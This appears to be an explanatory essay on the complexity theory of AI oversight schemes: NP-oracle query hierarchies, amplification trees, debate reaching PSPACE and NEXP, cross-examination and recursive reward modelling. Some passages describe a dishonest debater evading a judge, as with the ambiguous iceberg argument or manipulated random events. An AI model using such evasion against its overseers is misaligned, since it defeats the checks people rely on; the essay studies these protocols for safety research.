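A "no" is harder to check. Chang (1991), in *On the Structure of NP Computations under Boolean Operators*, uses the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Anyone can check that a proposed tour visits every city and add up its length. But nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that no better tour exists, and most complexity theorists believe no such method exists. The overseer therefore has to trust the helper whenever it replies "no". A real solver may also run out of time, and a trained model may miss a solution that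 exists, but the theorems assume that the helper does neither.

### Chains and trees above the helper

Suppose only the overseers at level 0 can reach the helper, and each may ask it one question. A chain has a single overseer at level 0, so it asks only one question however long it is. If the chain has polynomial depth, one algorithm can do the work of all its overseers using that one question. Such a chain therefore solves exactly the problems in P^NP[1]. This class includes the problems in NP and the same problems with their answers reversed, since an overseer can turn a "yes" into a "no".

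A tree of depth *d* with two questions per overseer has 2ᵈ overseers at level 0, so it can ask the helper up to 2ᵈ questions. Ten levels are enough for 1,000 questions. Each question can depend on earlier answers, because the overseers can repeatedly split an algorithm's run in half, as they did to turn a long chain into a shallow tree. Trees of logarithmic depth therefore solve exactly the problems in P^NP.

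Deeper delegation doesn't need the helper. Trees of polynomial depth and chains of exponential depth already solve everything in PSPACE, and an algorithm with polynomial memory can answer an NP question itself by trying every possible proof.

If each overseer in a chain could question both the helper and the level below, each would ask two questions, so the delegation would count as a tree. The helper would answer one question per level.

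### Replacing adaptive questions with parallel ones

An overseer with two adaptive questions asks *q*₁ first, then *q*₂ if the answer is "no" or *q*₃ if it is "yes". The overseer can work out both follow-up questions in advance by pretending to have received each answer. So it can ask all three questions together, then ignore the follow-up it didn't need.

With *k* adaptive questions, there is one possible first question, at most two possible second questions, and at most four possible third questions. The total is at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ − 1. This bound holds for any oracle that gives fixed yes-or-no answers, including one that stands for human judgement.

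The overseer has to write out all these questions, so its work stays polynomial only if *k* grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. For *k* = 100, it would have to write about 10³⁰ questions.

### Replacing parallel questions with adaptive ones

The other direction depends on the overseer's ability to combine many questions into one, which is a special property of NP. Suppose the overseer wants to know which of 1,023 formulas are satisfiable so that it can reach a yes-or-no verdict. "Are at least 512 of them satisfiable?" is an NP question, because a list of 512 of the formulas with a satisfying assignment for each proves a "yes". There are 1,024 possible totals, from 0 to 1,023, and each such question halves the range, so ten questions find the exact total.

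The overseer still doesn't know which formulas are satisfiable, but one more question determines the verdict. If the total is 700, the overseer asks whether there are 700 formulas, with a satisfying assignment for each, such that the verdict is "yes" if these and no others are satisfiable. Only the right set of 700 has a satisfying assignment for every formula. In general, *k* + 1 adaptive questions can replace 2ᵏ − 1 parallel ones. Buss and Hay (1987) used this kind of counting in *On Truth-Table Reducibility to SAT and the Difference Hierarchy over NP* to show that polynomially many parallel questions solve the same problems as logarithmically many adaptive ones. Klaus Wagner did the same independently.

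Beigel (1991) saved the extra question by counting changes in the overseer's verdict instead of "yes" answers. The overseer first assumes that every formula is unsatisfiable and works out a provisional verdict. If the satisfiable formulas are then revealed to it in batches, in some order, this verdict may flip several times. Whether some order makes it flip at least *i* times is an NP question, with the batches and their satisfying assignments as the proof.

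Let *j* be the largest possible number of flips. After *j* flips, revealing all the remaining satisfiable formulas can't flip the verdict again, so the correct verdict is the provisional one if *j* is even and its opposite if *j* is odd. Each flip needs at least one new formula, so *j* is between 0 and 2ᵏ − 1, and *k* questions are enough to find it.

For example, let the verdict be "yes" if *F*₁ is satisfiable and *F*₂ is not, or if *F*₃ is satisfiable. The provisional verdict is "no". If all three formulas are satisfiable, revealing them in order flips the verdict three times, to "yes", back to "no" and to "yes" again, so the final verdict is "yes". If only *F*₁ and *F*₂ are satisfiable, at most two flips are possible, so the final verdict is "no". The overseer first asks whether two flips are possible. If they are, it asks about three, and otherwise it asks about one.

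These conversions reduce the number of questions but not necessarily the amount of work. A formula that expresses "at least 512 of these 1,023 formulas are satisfiable" is more than a thousand times as long as a typical formula on the list. The oracle answers it in one step, but it may be much harder for a real solver than the separate formulas.

They also apply only to yes-or-no verdicts. If the overseer wants to know *which* of three formulas are satisfiable, two yes-or-no answers can distinguish only four of the eight possible results. Chang and Squire recount in *Bounded Query Functions with Limited Output Bits* that P would equal NP if two adaptive questions could always replace three parallel ones for such tasks. They then study a task whose result has only two bits. The first bit is the verdict from the last example, and the second shows whether an odd number of the three formulas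 are satisfiable. Two adaptive questions are enough to find either bit alone, and two yes-or-no answers can distinguish all four possible results. But Chang and Squire prove that two questions can't always find both bits unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, meaning that beyond some level, more alternations of "there is" and "for all" add no new problems.

### The largest clique and the shortest tour

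Suppose a graph has 1,000 vertices, each standing for a person, and an edge between every two people who know each other. A clique is a group in which everyone knows everyone else. To find the size of the largest clique, the overseer can ask "Is there a clique of at least 501 people?" and keep halving the range. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, ten adaptive questions are enough. The parallel method asks about every size at once, which takes about 1,000 questions. If each reply takes an hour, the adaptive method needs one solver for ten hours, and the parallel method needs 1,000 solvers for one hour.

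A rough answer takes fewer questions. To find the size to within a factor of two, the overseer only has to choose among ten ranges (1, 2–3, 4–7 and so on up to 512–1,000), which takes four questions. *Bounded Queries, Approximations and the Boolean Hierarchy* (Chang, 1999) describes earlier work that found a tight trade-off of this kind, with closer approximations requiring more questions.

The shortest tour through 1,000 cities can require far more questions. If distances can have 300 digits, there are more than 10³⁰⁰ possible lengths. Repeatedly halving the range finds the right one in about 1,000 questions, while the parallel method would need a question for each possible length. The gap between the two methods is much smaller for real roads. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart in a straight line over the surface, so a tour with 1,000 legs of that kind is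 at most 20 million kilometres long, and halving finds its length to the nearest kilometre in 25 questions.

In 1988, Mark Krentel proved that tours need more questions than cliques unless P equals NP. The reason is easier to see in the simpler task of finding a formula's largest satisfying assignment, where each assignment is read as a binary number. An overseer can find it with one question per variable. If about log *n* questions were always enough, there would be only polynomially many possible sequences of replies, so an algorithm without a helper could try them all and check each result. If the formula is satisfiable, one of the results would be a satisfying assignment. The algorithm would therefore solve satisfiability in polynomial time, so P would equal NP.

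The same idea describes any computation with an NP helper. The helper's replies form a binary number, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Among all sequences of replies in which every "yes" has a valid proof, the true sequence is the largest. At the first place where another such sequence differs from the true one, both answer the same question, because the earlier replies match. A false "yes" would have no proof, so the other sequence must have a false "no" there, which makes it smaller. Chang points out that finding this maximum is enough to recover the whole computation. The number of questions thus corresponds to the number of binary digits in the quantity that the overseer tries to maximize, about 10 for the clique and 1,000 for the tour with very long distances.

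Krentel's separation concerns tasks with long answers. For yes-or-no problems, researchers believe that logarithmically many questions are weaker than polynomially many, but nobody had shown by 2021 whether this is true, according to *On polynomially many queries to NP or QMA oracles* (Gharibian and Rudolph, 2021). Deciding whether a given number divides the size of the largest clique is among the hardest problems solvable with logarithmically many questions, and deciding whether it divides the length of the shortest tour is among the hardest solvable with polynomially many.

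### Does one more question help?

Suppose someone claims that the largest clique has exactly 20 people. The claim is true if there is a clique of 20 and none of 21, so it combines two NP questions. The Boolean hierarchy classifies problems by how many NP conditions they combine. Level 1 is NP. At level 2, the answer is yes when one NP condition holds and another doesn't. Level 3 adds "or a third one holds", level 4 adds "and a fourth one doesn't", and so on. With *m* parallel questions, an overseer can solve every problem at level *m* and none beyond level *m* + 1.

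According to Chang, complexity theorists in 1987 were proving that various hierarchies collapse, and many suspected that the Boolean hierarchy would too. Jim Kadin then proved that if it stopped growing at any level, the polynomial hierarchy would also collapse.

The proof is simplest for level 2. If the hierarchy stopped there, each level 2 problem would also have the form "one formula is unsatisfiable or another is satisfiable". A polynomial-time procedure could then turn any two formulas *A* and *B* into two others, *C* and *D*, such that these statements are either both true or both false:

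- *A* is satisfiable and *B* is not.
- *C* is unsatisfiable or *D* is satisfiable.

A satisfying assignment for *D* shows that the second statement is true, so the first must be true too, which proves that *B* is unsatisfiable. An unsatisfiable formula *B* is called easy if some *A* of the same length leads to a satisfiable *D*. If every unsatisfiable formula of a given length is easy, they all have short proofs of unsatisfiability.

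Otherwise, at least one of them, *H*, is hard and can be used as *B*. Then *D* is unsatisfiable for every *A* of that length. Since *H* is unsatisfiable, the two statements reduce to "*A* is satisfiable" and "*C* is unsatisfiable". A satisfying assignment for *C* therefore proves that *A* is unsatisfiable.

Either way, unsatisfiable formulas would have short proofs that a checker could verify with one hint for each formula length. The hint is either a hard formula or the fact that none exists. Chee Yap had already shown that this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its third level.

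Kadin's theorem implies that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, adding one question to any constant number of questions enlarges the class. The survey *What's Up with Downward Collapse* (1999) covers nine papers that drew increasingly strong consequences from the same kind of assumption. *Proving SAT does not have Small Circuits*, by Fortnow, Pavan and Sengupta, shows that if one question were as good as two, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to a class within its second level. *Some Connections between Bounded Query Classes and Non-Uniform Complexity*, by Amir, Beigel and Gasarch (2000), proves a similar result for tasks with longer answers, even when the number of questions grows like log *n*.

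With other helpers, an extra parallel question can be useless even when further ones would help. *Gaps in Bounded Query Hierarchies* (Beigel, 1998) constructs an oracle for which four parallel questions solve no more problems than three, but five solve more. This cannot happen with adaptive questions, whatever the oracle.

### What each question may remember

Suppose an overseer wants to ask 1,000 NP questions in a row, each depending on the answer to the one before. The overseer can write two versions of every question after the first, one for each possible previous answer, and ask all 1,999 in parallel. Starting with the first question, it then uses each answer to pick the right version of the next. By Beigel's theorem, 11 adaptive questions are enough to reach the verdict.

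The same method works if the overseers pass on a little more information. Imagine a line of 1,000 overseers, each of whom receives one of five states, asks the helper one question and passes on a new state. There are at most 5,000 combinations of overseer and state, so 5,000 parallel questions, or 13 adaptive ones, are enough. But if each question may depend on all the earlier answers, the last question can have 2⁹⁹⁹ versions. With polynomially long messages, such a line can solve every problem in P^NP. Both lines ask 1,000 questions, so the important difference is how much of the past each question can depend on.

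We can draw these dependencies as a query graph, with a point for each question and an arrow from each question to those that use its answer. Gottlob (1995), in *NP Trees and Carnap's Modal Logic*, proved that logarithmically many adaptive questions are enough if the graph is a tree, where each answer is used by at most one later question. A path is the simplest tree. If the graph can have any shape without loops, the class of solvable problems is all of P^NP.

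Trees are harder than paths because one question may depend on 100 earlier answers and so have 2¹⁰⁰ versions. Gottlob's method instead gives every "yes" a weight and searches for the sequence of replies with the largest total weight, counting only sequences in which every "yes" has a proof. If each question has more weight than all the later questions that depend on it combined, a false "no" always loses more weight than it could add through later answers, so the sequence with the largest total is the true one. This generalizes binary numbers, in which each digit is worth more than all the digits after it combined.

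On a path of 1,000 questions, the weights would have to double at every step, and the search would again take about 1,000 questions. In a tree of logarithmic depth, the weights stay polynomial and the search takes about log *n* questions. Gottlob therefore first makes deep trees shallower. A question that depends on an earlier answer can be split into two copies, one that assumes "yes" and one that assumes "no", so both can be asked without waiting for that answer. A final step picks the copy whose assumption was correct.

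Gharibian and Rudolph extended this to graphs that are not trees. Their bound depends on separators, sets of questions whose removal splits the graph into parts. Once the overseer has assumed answers for the separator, the parts no longer depend on each other, and it can split each part the same way. If *s* questions are always enough for a split, about *s* · log *n* adaptive questions replace the whole graph, and the overseer's work takes 2^O(*s* log *n*) steps. If *s* is constant, the overseer needs only polynomial time and logarithmically many questions. If *s* is close to *n*, the bound is useless, since the overseer could try every combination of answers in that time.

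Shallow graphs also need few questions, whatever their structure. Gharibian and Rudolph show that about *d* · log *n* questions are enough for a graph of depth *d*. For example, suppose an overseer asks 1,000 questions in parallel, uses the answers to write 1,000 more, and then reaches a verdict. It can find the number of "yes" answers in the first round with 10 questions and the number in the second with another 10, and settle the verdict with one more. Buss and Hay had already proved that any constant number of parallel rounds can solve only the problems that one round can.

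### Reducing errors with a single question

An overseer that uses randomness in its reasoning may be wrong even if the helper never is. The usual remedy is to repeat the reasoning many times and take a majority vote, but each repetition may require a separate question to the helper. Watson (2018), in *Amplification with One NP Oracle Query*, worked out how much an overseer can reduce its chance of error if it may ask only one question.

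If the overseer always repeats the helper's answer as its own, it can easily improve its accuracy. It prepares many random attempts and asks whether most of their questions have the answer "yes", which is a single NP question. This is harder when some attempts reverse the helper's answer, because the overseer must then compare the number of "yes" answers among those attempts with the number among the attempts that repeat it. The overseer can use an NP question to test whether either count reaches a given threshold, but not, in general, which count is larger. Watson's algorithm picks a group and a threshold at random and tests only whether that group's count reaches the threshold.

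The resulting limits rise in steps with the overseer's starting accuracy. With one question, an overseer that is right more than 75% of the time can get arbitrarily close to 100%, but one that is right 70% of the time can reach only about 75%, and one that is right 65% of the time only about 67%. No argument that would stay valid when everyone has access to the same arbitrary oracle can establish noticeably higher accuracy for these last two. With two parallel questions, the overseer that starts at 70% can also approach 100%.

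The number of questions needed also depends on the type of error the overseer makes. Suppose it never says "yes" wrongly but often misses a correct "yes". If it finds a correct "yes" more than half the time, one question to the helper is enough to bring it close to certainty. If it finds one less often, but still with a noticeable probability, one question raises its success rate to 50%, and two parallel questions bring it close to certainty.

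## How does debate reach PSPACE along a single line of argument?

A debate can settle every problem in PSPACE because the debaters search a tree of possible moves before making each one. The transcript has no branches because it records only the moves they choose, so the judge never sees the rest of the tree.

In the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. After a fixed number of turns, a judge picks a winner, and the other debater loses. A debate with polynomially many turns is a chain of polynomial length. Chains of overseers of this length can solve only problems in P because each overseer takes polynomially many steps. In a debate, only the judge has that limit, so a debater may compare exponentially many statements, and work out the opponent's best reply to each, before choosing one.

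### A debate about three variables

The formula "there is an *x* such that for all *y* there is a *z* with (*x* or *y*) and (not *y* or *z*)" has a full tree with eight leaves. In a debate, Alice argues that the formula is true and sets *x* and *z*, while Bob argues that it is false and sets *y*:

```
Alice sets x = 1.     With x = 0, Bob would set y = 0 and win.
   |
Bob sets y = 1.       Setting y = 0 would lose as well.
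   |
Alice sets z = 1.     With z = 0, Bob would win.
   |
The judge checks (1 or 1) and (not 1 or 1), which is true. Alice wins.
```

The judge checks only one leaf, which is evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters play well. Suppose the debate starts with *x* already set to 0. Alice's claim is then false, because Bob can set *y* to 0. But if Bob sets *y* to 1 by mistake, Alice sets *z* to 1 and wins, so the judge reaches the wrong verdict despite checking the leaf correctly. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur who watches two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves, but can count the final score and conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

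The full tree for this formula needs 15 overseers, whereas the debate takes three moves and one check. With 50 variables, the tree needs more than two quadrillion overseers, while the debate takes 50 moves and still only one check. Amplification also avoids building the tree, by having the overseer work out the answer for one position from the model's answers for the two positions that can follow it. In debate, the judge scores only finished games, and the debaters have to learn from many of them which earlier positions are winning. Both kinds of model need the same ability, since a debater that always plays well must in effect be able to evaluate every position it might reach.

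Debate has an advantage over amplification when a question has many possible answers. If the question is where to go on holiday, Alice might name Alaska and Bob might reply with Bali. A judge who can compare any two destinations can find the best one in these two moves, because if Alice names anything worse, Bob can name something better and win. With 1,024 destinations, an amplification tree with two questions per overseer needs a depth of 10, since each level can only halve the list. Irving and colleagues also point out that a human overseer has to think of the right subquestions, which may be too hard for people, whereas in debate the opponent finds them. Debate loses this advantage if engineers train the question-asking part of an amplified system to expose errors in the system's answers.

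### What *k* searches in a row can solve

To compare debates with other chains, suppose that a strong system searches on behalf of each overseer. The overseer considers every text *x* up to some polynomial length. For each *x*, it may ask the next overseer one yes-or-no question before accepting or rejecting *x*. It answers "yes" if it accepts at least one *x*. The last overseer checks each *x* without asking a question.

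One such overseer can solve exactly the problems in NP. With two, the first can ask the second, for each *x*, whether some *y* makes the final check fail, and accept *x* if the answer is no. Together they can solve problems of the form "there is an *x* such that for all *y*", which are at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Each further overseer adds one more quantifier, so *k* of them can solve every problem at level *k* whose form starts with "there is".

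A chain of *k* overseers can solve only problems that can be stated with at most *k* alternating choices. The first overseer accepts an *x* either because the next one replied "yes" or because it replied "no". By induction, "the reply is yes" is a statement with *k*−1 alternating choices that starts with "there is", and "the reply is no" is one that starts with "for all". Putting "there is an *x*" in front of either statement gives at most *k* alternating choices.

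An overseer that searches gains nothing from being allowed to ask a hundred questions about a candidate instead of one. It can search for a candidate together with predictions of all hundred replies and, for each predicted "yes", the text that would justify it. It then needs to ask only whether any of the predictions is wrong. Extra questions probably do help overseers that don't search.

With polynomially many searching overseers, the chain solves exactly the problems in PSPACE. One overseer per variable is enough to decide a quantified Boolean formula. Conversely, an algorithm can simulate the chain in polynomial space by trying candidates one after another and storing only the current one for each overseer. As with ordinary chains, the length of every message has to stay polynomial in the length of the original question.

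Long chains can work with very small searches, since an overseer who sets one variable chooses between two candidates. A short chain needs large searches, because one polynomial-time overseer could carry out any fixed number of searches through polynomially many candidates alone. For example, three overseers with 1,000 candidates each would have only a billion combinations between them.

These results are much older than the idea of using debate for AI safety. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, credits the result for a fixed number of rounds to Larry Stockmeyer and Celia Wrathall in 1976, and the result for polynomially many rounds to Chandra and Stockmeyer in the same year. Irving and colleagues matched each length of debate to a way of training a model:

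| Moves | Form of the question | Class | Kind of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The judge answers alone | P | Supervised learning |
| 1 | There is an *x* | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| 2 | There is an *x* such that for all *y* | Level 2 of the polynomial hierarchy | Two-round games |
| *k* | *k* alternating choices | Level *k* of the polynomial hierarchy | *k*-round games |
| Polynomially many | No fixed limit on the choices | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

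The opponent's goal matters as much as its ability to search. If Bob also wanted the judge to say "yes", the two debaters would in effect choose one long text together, and the debate would solve only problems in NP. But Bob doesn't always need to be clever. Adi Shamir proved that a single debater can convince a judge of any true PSPACE statement when the opponent only plays random strings, and the judge has only a limited chance of accepting a false one. Shamir's proof requires rewriting the judge's check as a polynomial, which nobody can do with a person's judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* points out that earlier single-prover results fail for this reason when a computation consults human judgement, and develops single-prover methods for AI safety.

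### Recursive reward modelling

The same analysis applies to a training method that doesn't use formal debate. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from reward modelling, in which a user rates outcomes, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and an agent learns to produce outcomes that the reward model scores highly. For hard tasks, the paper applies this method recursively. The first agent learns from the user's unaided ratings, and each later agent learns from a user who evaluates its work with the previous agent's help.

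One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a novel for every rating would take far too long, so a helper summarizes the plot, checks the grammar and describes how the characters develop. People can evaluate this help more easily than the novel, and the helper also learns its task through reward modelling.

In their comparison with complexity theory, a single agent corresponds to "there is an *x*", where the agent proposes the behaviour *x* and the user checks it, which gives NP. With one helper, the task corresponds to "there is an *x* such that for all *y*", and with *k* agents, to *k* alternating choices. This is the chain of searching overseers, so it reaches level *k* of the polynomial hierarchy at depth *k* and PSPACE at polynomial depth. In Hubinger's PSPACE proof in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, by contrast, the agents have nothing to search for, so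 the chain has to be exponentially deep.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) unrolls recursive reward modelling into a tree instead of a chain. This makes little difference to the complexity class, because overseers that can search gain nothing from extra questions.

Leike and colleagues assume that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They note that this fails for a bare yes-or-no answer, since judging whether "yes" is right is as hard as answering the question. The assumption holds again if the agent must also give an explanation, which the user can check. In the terms used here, a bare answer gives the agent only two candidates to search through.

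### Does splitting up a task look like "there is" and "for all"?

A reader doubted the analogy in the comments on *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018), the forum post that introduced the paper. The reader asked where the alternating choices are when an agent splits "What is 1+2+3+4?" into "What is 1+2?", "What is 3+4?" and the sum of the two results.

Jan Leike replied that the example describes a different method. Recursive reward modelling only requires splitting up the evaluation of a task, not the task itself. One agent proposes a plan *x*, another names its greatest weakness *y*, and the human judges the plan given that weakness. The first agent wins if some plan survives every objection. Christiano added that finding the action with the highest reward is NP-complete in general, and that the problem moves up a level of the polynomial hierarchy if the reward function can use an NP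 oracle. He called the analogy loose, since a real agent won't find the best action at every step.

Leike's reply depends on what the user rewards the helper for. A helper that searches for the worst flaw in a plan supplies a "for all" quantifier, because a plan that survives the helper's objection would survive any other. If the user rewarded the helper for making plans look good, both agents would be searching for the same thing, and the method would again reach only NP.

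The sum can be put in the same form, though. Alice claims that the total is 10, that 1+2 is 3 and that 3+4 is 7. The judge can see that 3 and 7 make 10, and Bob chooses which of the other two claims to dispute. Alice's answer is right if there are partial answers that add up to it and, for every choice Bob might make, the one he disputes is correct.

Any delegation tree can become a debate in this way. At each overseer, Alice writes down the replies the overseer would receive, and Bob disputes either one reply or the way the overseer combined them. If Bob disputes a reply, the debate moves down one level. If he disputes the combining step, the judge does that one overseer's work and the debate ends. A tree of depth *d* therefore becomes a debate of roughly 2*d* moves, however many leaves it has.

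Irving and colleagues use this method to count prime numbers. There are 172 primes up to 1,024, of which 97 are at most 512. Suppose Alice claims there are 173, with 97 in the lower half and 76 in the upper half. Bob disputes the upper half, so Alice must divide the 76 between two smaller ranges. After ten disputes in total, the range contains a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For numbers of up to 100 bits, the same debate takes 100 disputes, although the range contains more than 10³⁰ numbers.

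### Finding one wrong step in a million

Suppose Alice has run a computation of a million steps and misreports the result. Bob can locate a wrong step in two ways.

The first is to halve the run repeatedly. Alice states the machine's configuration at the midpoint, Bob says which half contains the error, and they continue with that half. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, 20 rounds reduce a million-step run to a single step, which the judge checks. The shallow trees that replaced long chains used the same midpoints, but their overseers had to work through both halves, while the debaters examine only the disputed half. Nobody has to write out the whole run, so halving also works for a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which takes 100 rounds. However, halving requires every step to have one correct outcome. If the computation simulates a random process, a dishonest Alice can choose the random events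 so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely.

In the second method, Alice writes out all the steps at once and Bob names one that is wrong. If Alice's result is wrong and the starting configuration is right, the run must contain a first wrong step, and Bob can point to it. Naming one of a million steps takes about 20 bits, the same as in the first method, but Bob sends them in one move instead of 20. Complexity theorists who study debate call this cross-examination. It needs a transcript at least as long as the computation, but the judge can ignore nearly all of it.

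Both methods assume that Bob can find the error. A debater with unlimited computing power always can, but if the debaters are weaker, a long argument may contain an error that neither can find, which is a serious problem in practice. The original theorem may also require an honest debater to do exponentially more work than the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to avoid this with doubly-efficient debate.

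### Arguments too large to write down

Halving stops working if a single configuration is longer than the whole transcript, because Alice can then only describe the midpoint, and her description may fit many configurations. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports the same difficulty in debates between people about physics puzzles. In one puzzle, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water doesn't have to spill. If it includes the air, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater could therefore defend whichever half of the argument was challenged by choosing the meaning that made it true.

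Their remedy, which they also call cross-examination, lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made the claim. The copy doesn't know what has happened in the debate since, so it can't adjust its answer. In the iceberg debate, the honest side can ask a copy what "the iceberg" includes and then attack the half of the argument that fails under that meaning. If different copies give different answers, the honest side can show the judge the contradiction.

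According to Barnes and colleagues, this expands what debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has an exponentially long proof that an algorithm can check in exponential time. One example is deciding whether a Boolean formula with 2¹⁰⁰ three-variable clauses is satisfiable, given a small program that can produce any clause on demand. Alice claims that a satisfying assignment exists, but it is too long to write down. Bob names one clause and asks three separate copies of Alice for the value of one variable each.

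No copy knows which clause Bob has named, so its answer can't depend on the clause. The answers to all possible questions therefore make up one fixed assignment. If the formula is unsatisfiable, this assignment must violate some clause, and Bob names that clause. Both debaters are copies of the same model, so Bob can work out in advance what the copies will answer. If the copies choose their answers at random, Bob can ask several of them about the same variable until two disagree. The judge reads one clause and a few answers.

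Without the copies, debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because an algorithm can explore every possible debate in polynomial memory. The copies avoid this limit by committing Alice to an object that never appears in the transcript. Hubinger's overseers in the proof for EXP also ask about one cell of a huge tape at a time, but they get consistent answers because everyone follows the same fixed procedure. In debate, Alice might be dishonest, so the rules have to enforce consistency.

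Nobody can copy a human debater, so for experiments with people Barnes and colleagues suggested teams of two, a version they had not tested. One partner leaves the room and later answers the question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. Barnes and colleagues also think the game may have no equilibrium, because each debater wants to agree with its own copies while remaining unpredictable to an opponent that is also a copy. That would be a problem for the NEXP result, which assumes optimal play.

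### How many bits does the judge have to read?

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, counting both the question and the debate transcript, that a judge must read to reach the right verdict under optimal play. The judge reads one bit at a time and may use earlier bits to choose which to read next. The debaters know the whole question, and their transcript can be any length.

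Their first upper bound is the depth of a circuit that solves the problem, plus 1. Alice says the circuit outputs 1 and Bob says it outputs 0, and they trace back from the output toward the inputs. At an "or" gate, Alice points to an input she says is 1, since a single 1 makes the gate output 1. At an "and" gate, Bob points to an input he says is 0. Each choice takes one bit. They end at a bit of the question, which the judge reads to see who was right. A circuit of depth 20 therefore needs at most 21 bits, up to 20 for the choices and one for the bit of the question. The game works like the earlier one about the three-variable formula, with gates in place of variables.

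For a circuit with a million gates in a single line, that bound is over a million bits. The second bound uses cross-examination and depends on the circuit's size instead. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. If the values are all correct but contradict Alice's answer, he names the output gate. The judge reads the gate's number, its claimed value and the values of its two inputs, which takes log₂(circuit size) + 3 bits. For 2²⁰ gates, about a million, that is at most 23 bits.

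Alice still has to compute the million values in sequence, but with cross-examination the judge doesn't have to wait through that sequence or repeat any of it.

### Logarithmically many bits

The main theorem is that debates in which the judge reads O(log *n*) bits solve exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. These are the problems an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory and polynomially long advice that is fixed in advance for each question length.

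To show that O(log *n*) bits are enough, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with an ordinary debate for a PSPACE problem. Its judge takes polynomially many steps, so a circuit of some polynomial size *m* can compute the judge's verdict. After the debate, Alice writes out the value of every gate in this circuit and Bob points to a mistake, so they are in effect arguing about what the old judge should have concluded. The new judge reads only log₂ *m* + 3 bits, which is O(log *n*). Repeating this step can't cut the number further, since the new judge's own circuit may be so large that the next judge would have to read three more bits.

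For the other direction, suppose the judge reads at most *a* · log₂ *n* bits. Each bit has two possible values, so there are fewer than *nᵃ* places where the judge could look. The debaters can skip any round that the judge would never read. If a later move depends on a skipped reply, the honest debater can make up the opponent's reply, because a winning strategy must work against every reply. The debate now has polynomial length. The advice supplies a polynomial-size table of where the judge looks next after every possible sequence of bits, and a polynomial-time judge follows it.

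Advice is necessary because the definition of debate query complexity allows a different judge for each question length and does not require an algorithm that can find these judges.

O(log *n*) is also the best possible if the answer can depend on every bit of the question. A judge who reads ℓ bits can reach at most 2^ℓ − 1 different places, and these must include every bit of the question, since a bit the judge can never reach can't change the verdict. A million-bit question therefore requires reading at least 20 bits. The theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues doesn't prove their conclusion that around 20 bits are enough for a question of this length, whatever the problem. The upper bound is 43 bits if the original judge's work takes a circuit with *n*² gates, and 63 bits if it takes *n*³ gates. These numbers are still tiny compared with a million, but they count bits in a fully formal argument,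 and a person would also need to understand what the gate being checked represents.

Letting the judge toss coins hardly helps. Even with an error rate of up to one third, the judge has to read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits, or 17 for a million-bit question. Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor proved in the 1990s that a coin-tossing judge can settle any PSPACE problem by reading a *constant* number of bits of the debate. Their theorem is consistent with the newer bound because it doesn't count the bits the judge reads from the question, and the logarithm comes from those bits.

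A constant number of random checks would normally miss a single false step in a long argument, so Drucker's version of the theorem requires the debaters to write their moves in an error-correcting code. If Alice's claim is false, Bob can ensure that the transcript differs in many places from every transcript that would justify a "yes", which gives a few random checks a good chance of finding a problem. Drucker also shortened the encoded debate to a length nearly proportional to the size of the original judge's circuit.

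Proving that a particular problem needs more reading could be very hard. By the bound for circuit size, any problem that needs at least log₂ *n* + 6 bits also needs circuits with at least 8*n* gates. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in February 2026, the best proven lower bound for an explicit problem in NP was about 5*n* gates. Showing that a judge must read even six bits more than the minimum for such a problem would therefore have been a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

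## What do the PSPACE claims assume, and do they hold for feasible systems?

The claims that debate and amplification can solve every problem in PSPACE assume that trained systems play perfectly, however much computation this takes. Unless P equals PSPACE, no feasible system can do that for every such problem. The results that apply to feasible systems cover a smaller class, roughly the questions people could settle themselves given enough time, and show how to settle them with far fewer human judgements.

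### Whose time counts?

Irving et al. and Hubinger limit the human to polynomial time but do not count the time the trained systems take. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, the human gets the model's reply in a single step, however hard the question is.

Most of the power comes from this free access. In Hubinger's proof that HCH reaches PSPACE, the human carries out only one step of a Turing machine and leaves the rest to the model. If the model also had to run in polynomial time, the human and the model together would be a single polynomial-time algorithm, so the scheme could solve only problems in P. The same is true of debate, because one polynomial-time algorithm could then run both debaters and the judge.

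So supervision can't let feasible systems solve problems outside P. It can still save a lot of human effort, because a polynomial-time task may involve millions of judgements.

### What a judge can verify unaided

A judge who assumes nothing about how well the debaters play can't rely on Alice's win, because Bob may have missed a good reply. The judge can be sure of a "yes" only if the transcript proves it. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" has a short proof of this kind, which is why Irving and colleagues say that direct judging can solve the problems in NP and no others.

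Alice could in principle prove her claim about a quantified Boolean formula with 100 variables by writing out her whole strategy. But if Bob sets 50 of the variables, she needs a line of play for each of his 2⁵⁰ (more than a quadrillion) possible sequences of moves. The PSPACE theorem needs only one of these lines, because it assumes that Bob would choose a line on which Alice loses if there were one.

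### Can anyone build an optimal debater?

A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that reaching a high complexity class counts against a scheme. At equilibrium, where no debater could do better by playing differently, debate and amplification would solve problems outside P. In practice, nobody can build a machine that solves such problems, so nobody can build one that plays the equilibrium strategies. The existing safety arguments for these schemes are about those strategies, so they don't show that any system people can build would be safe.

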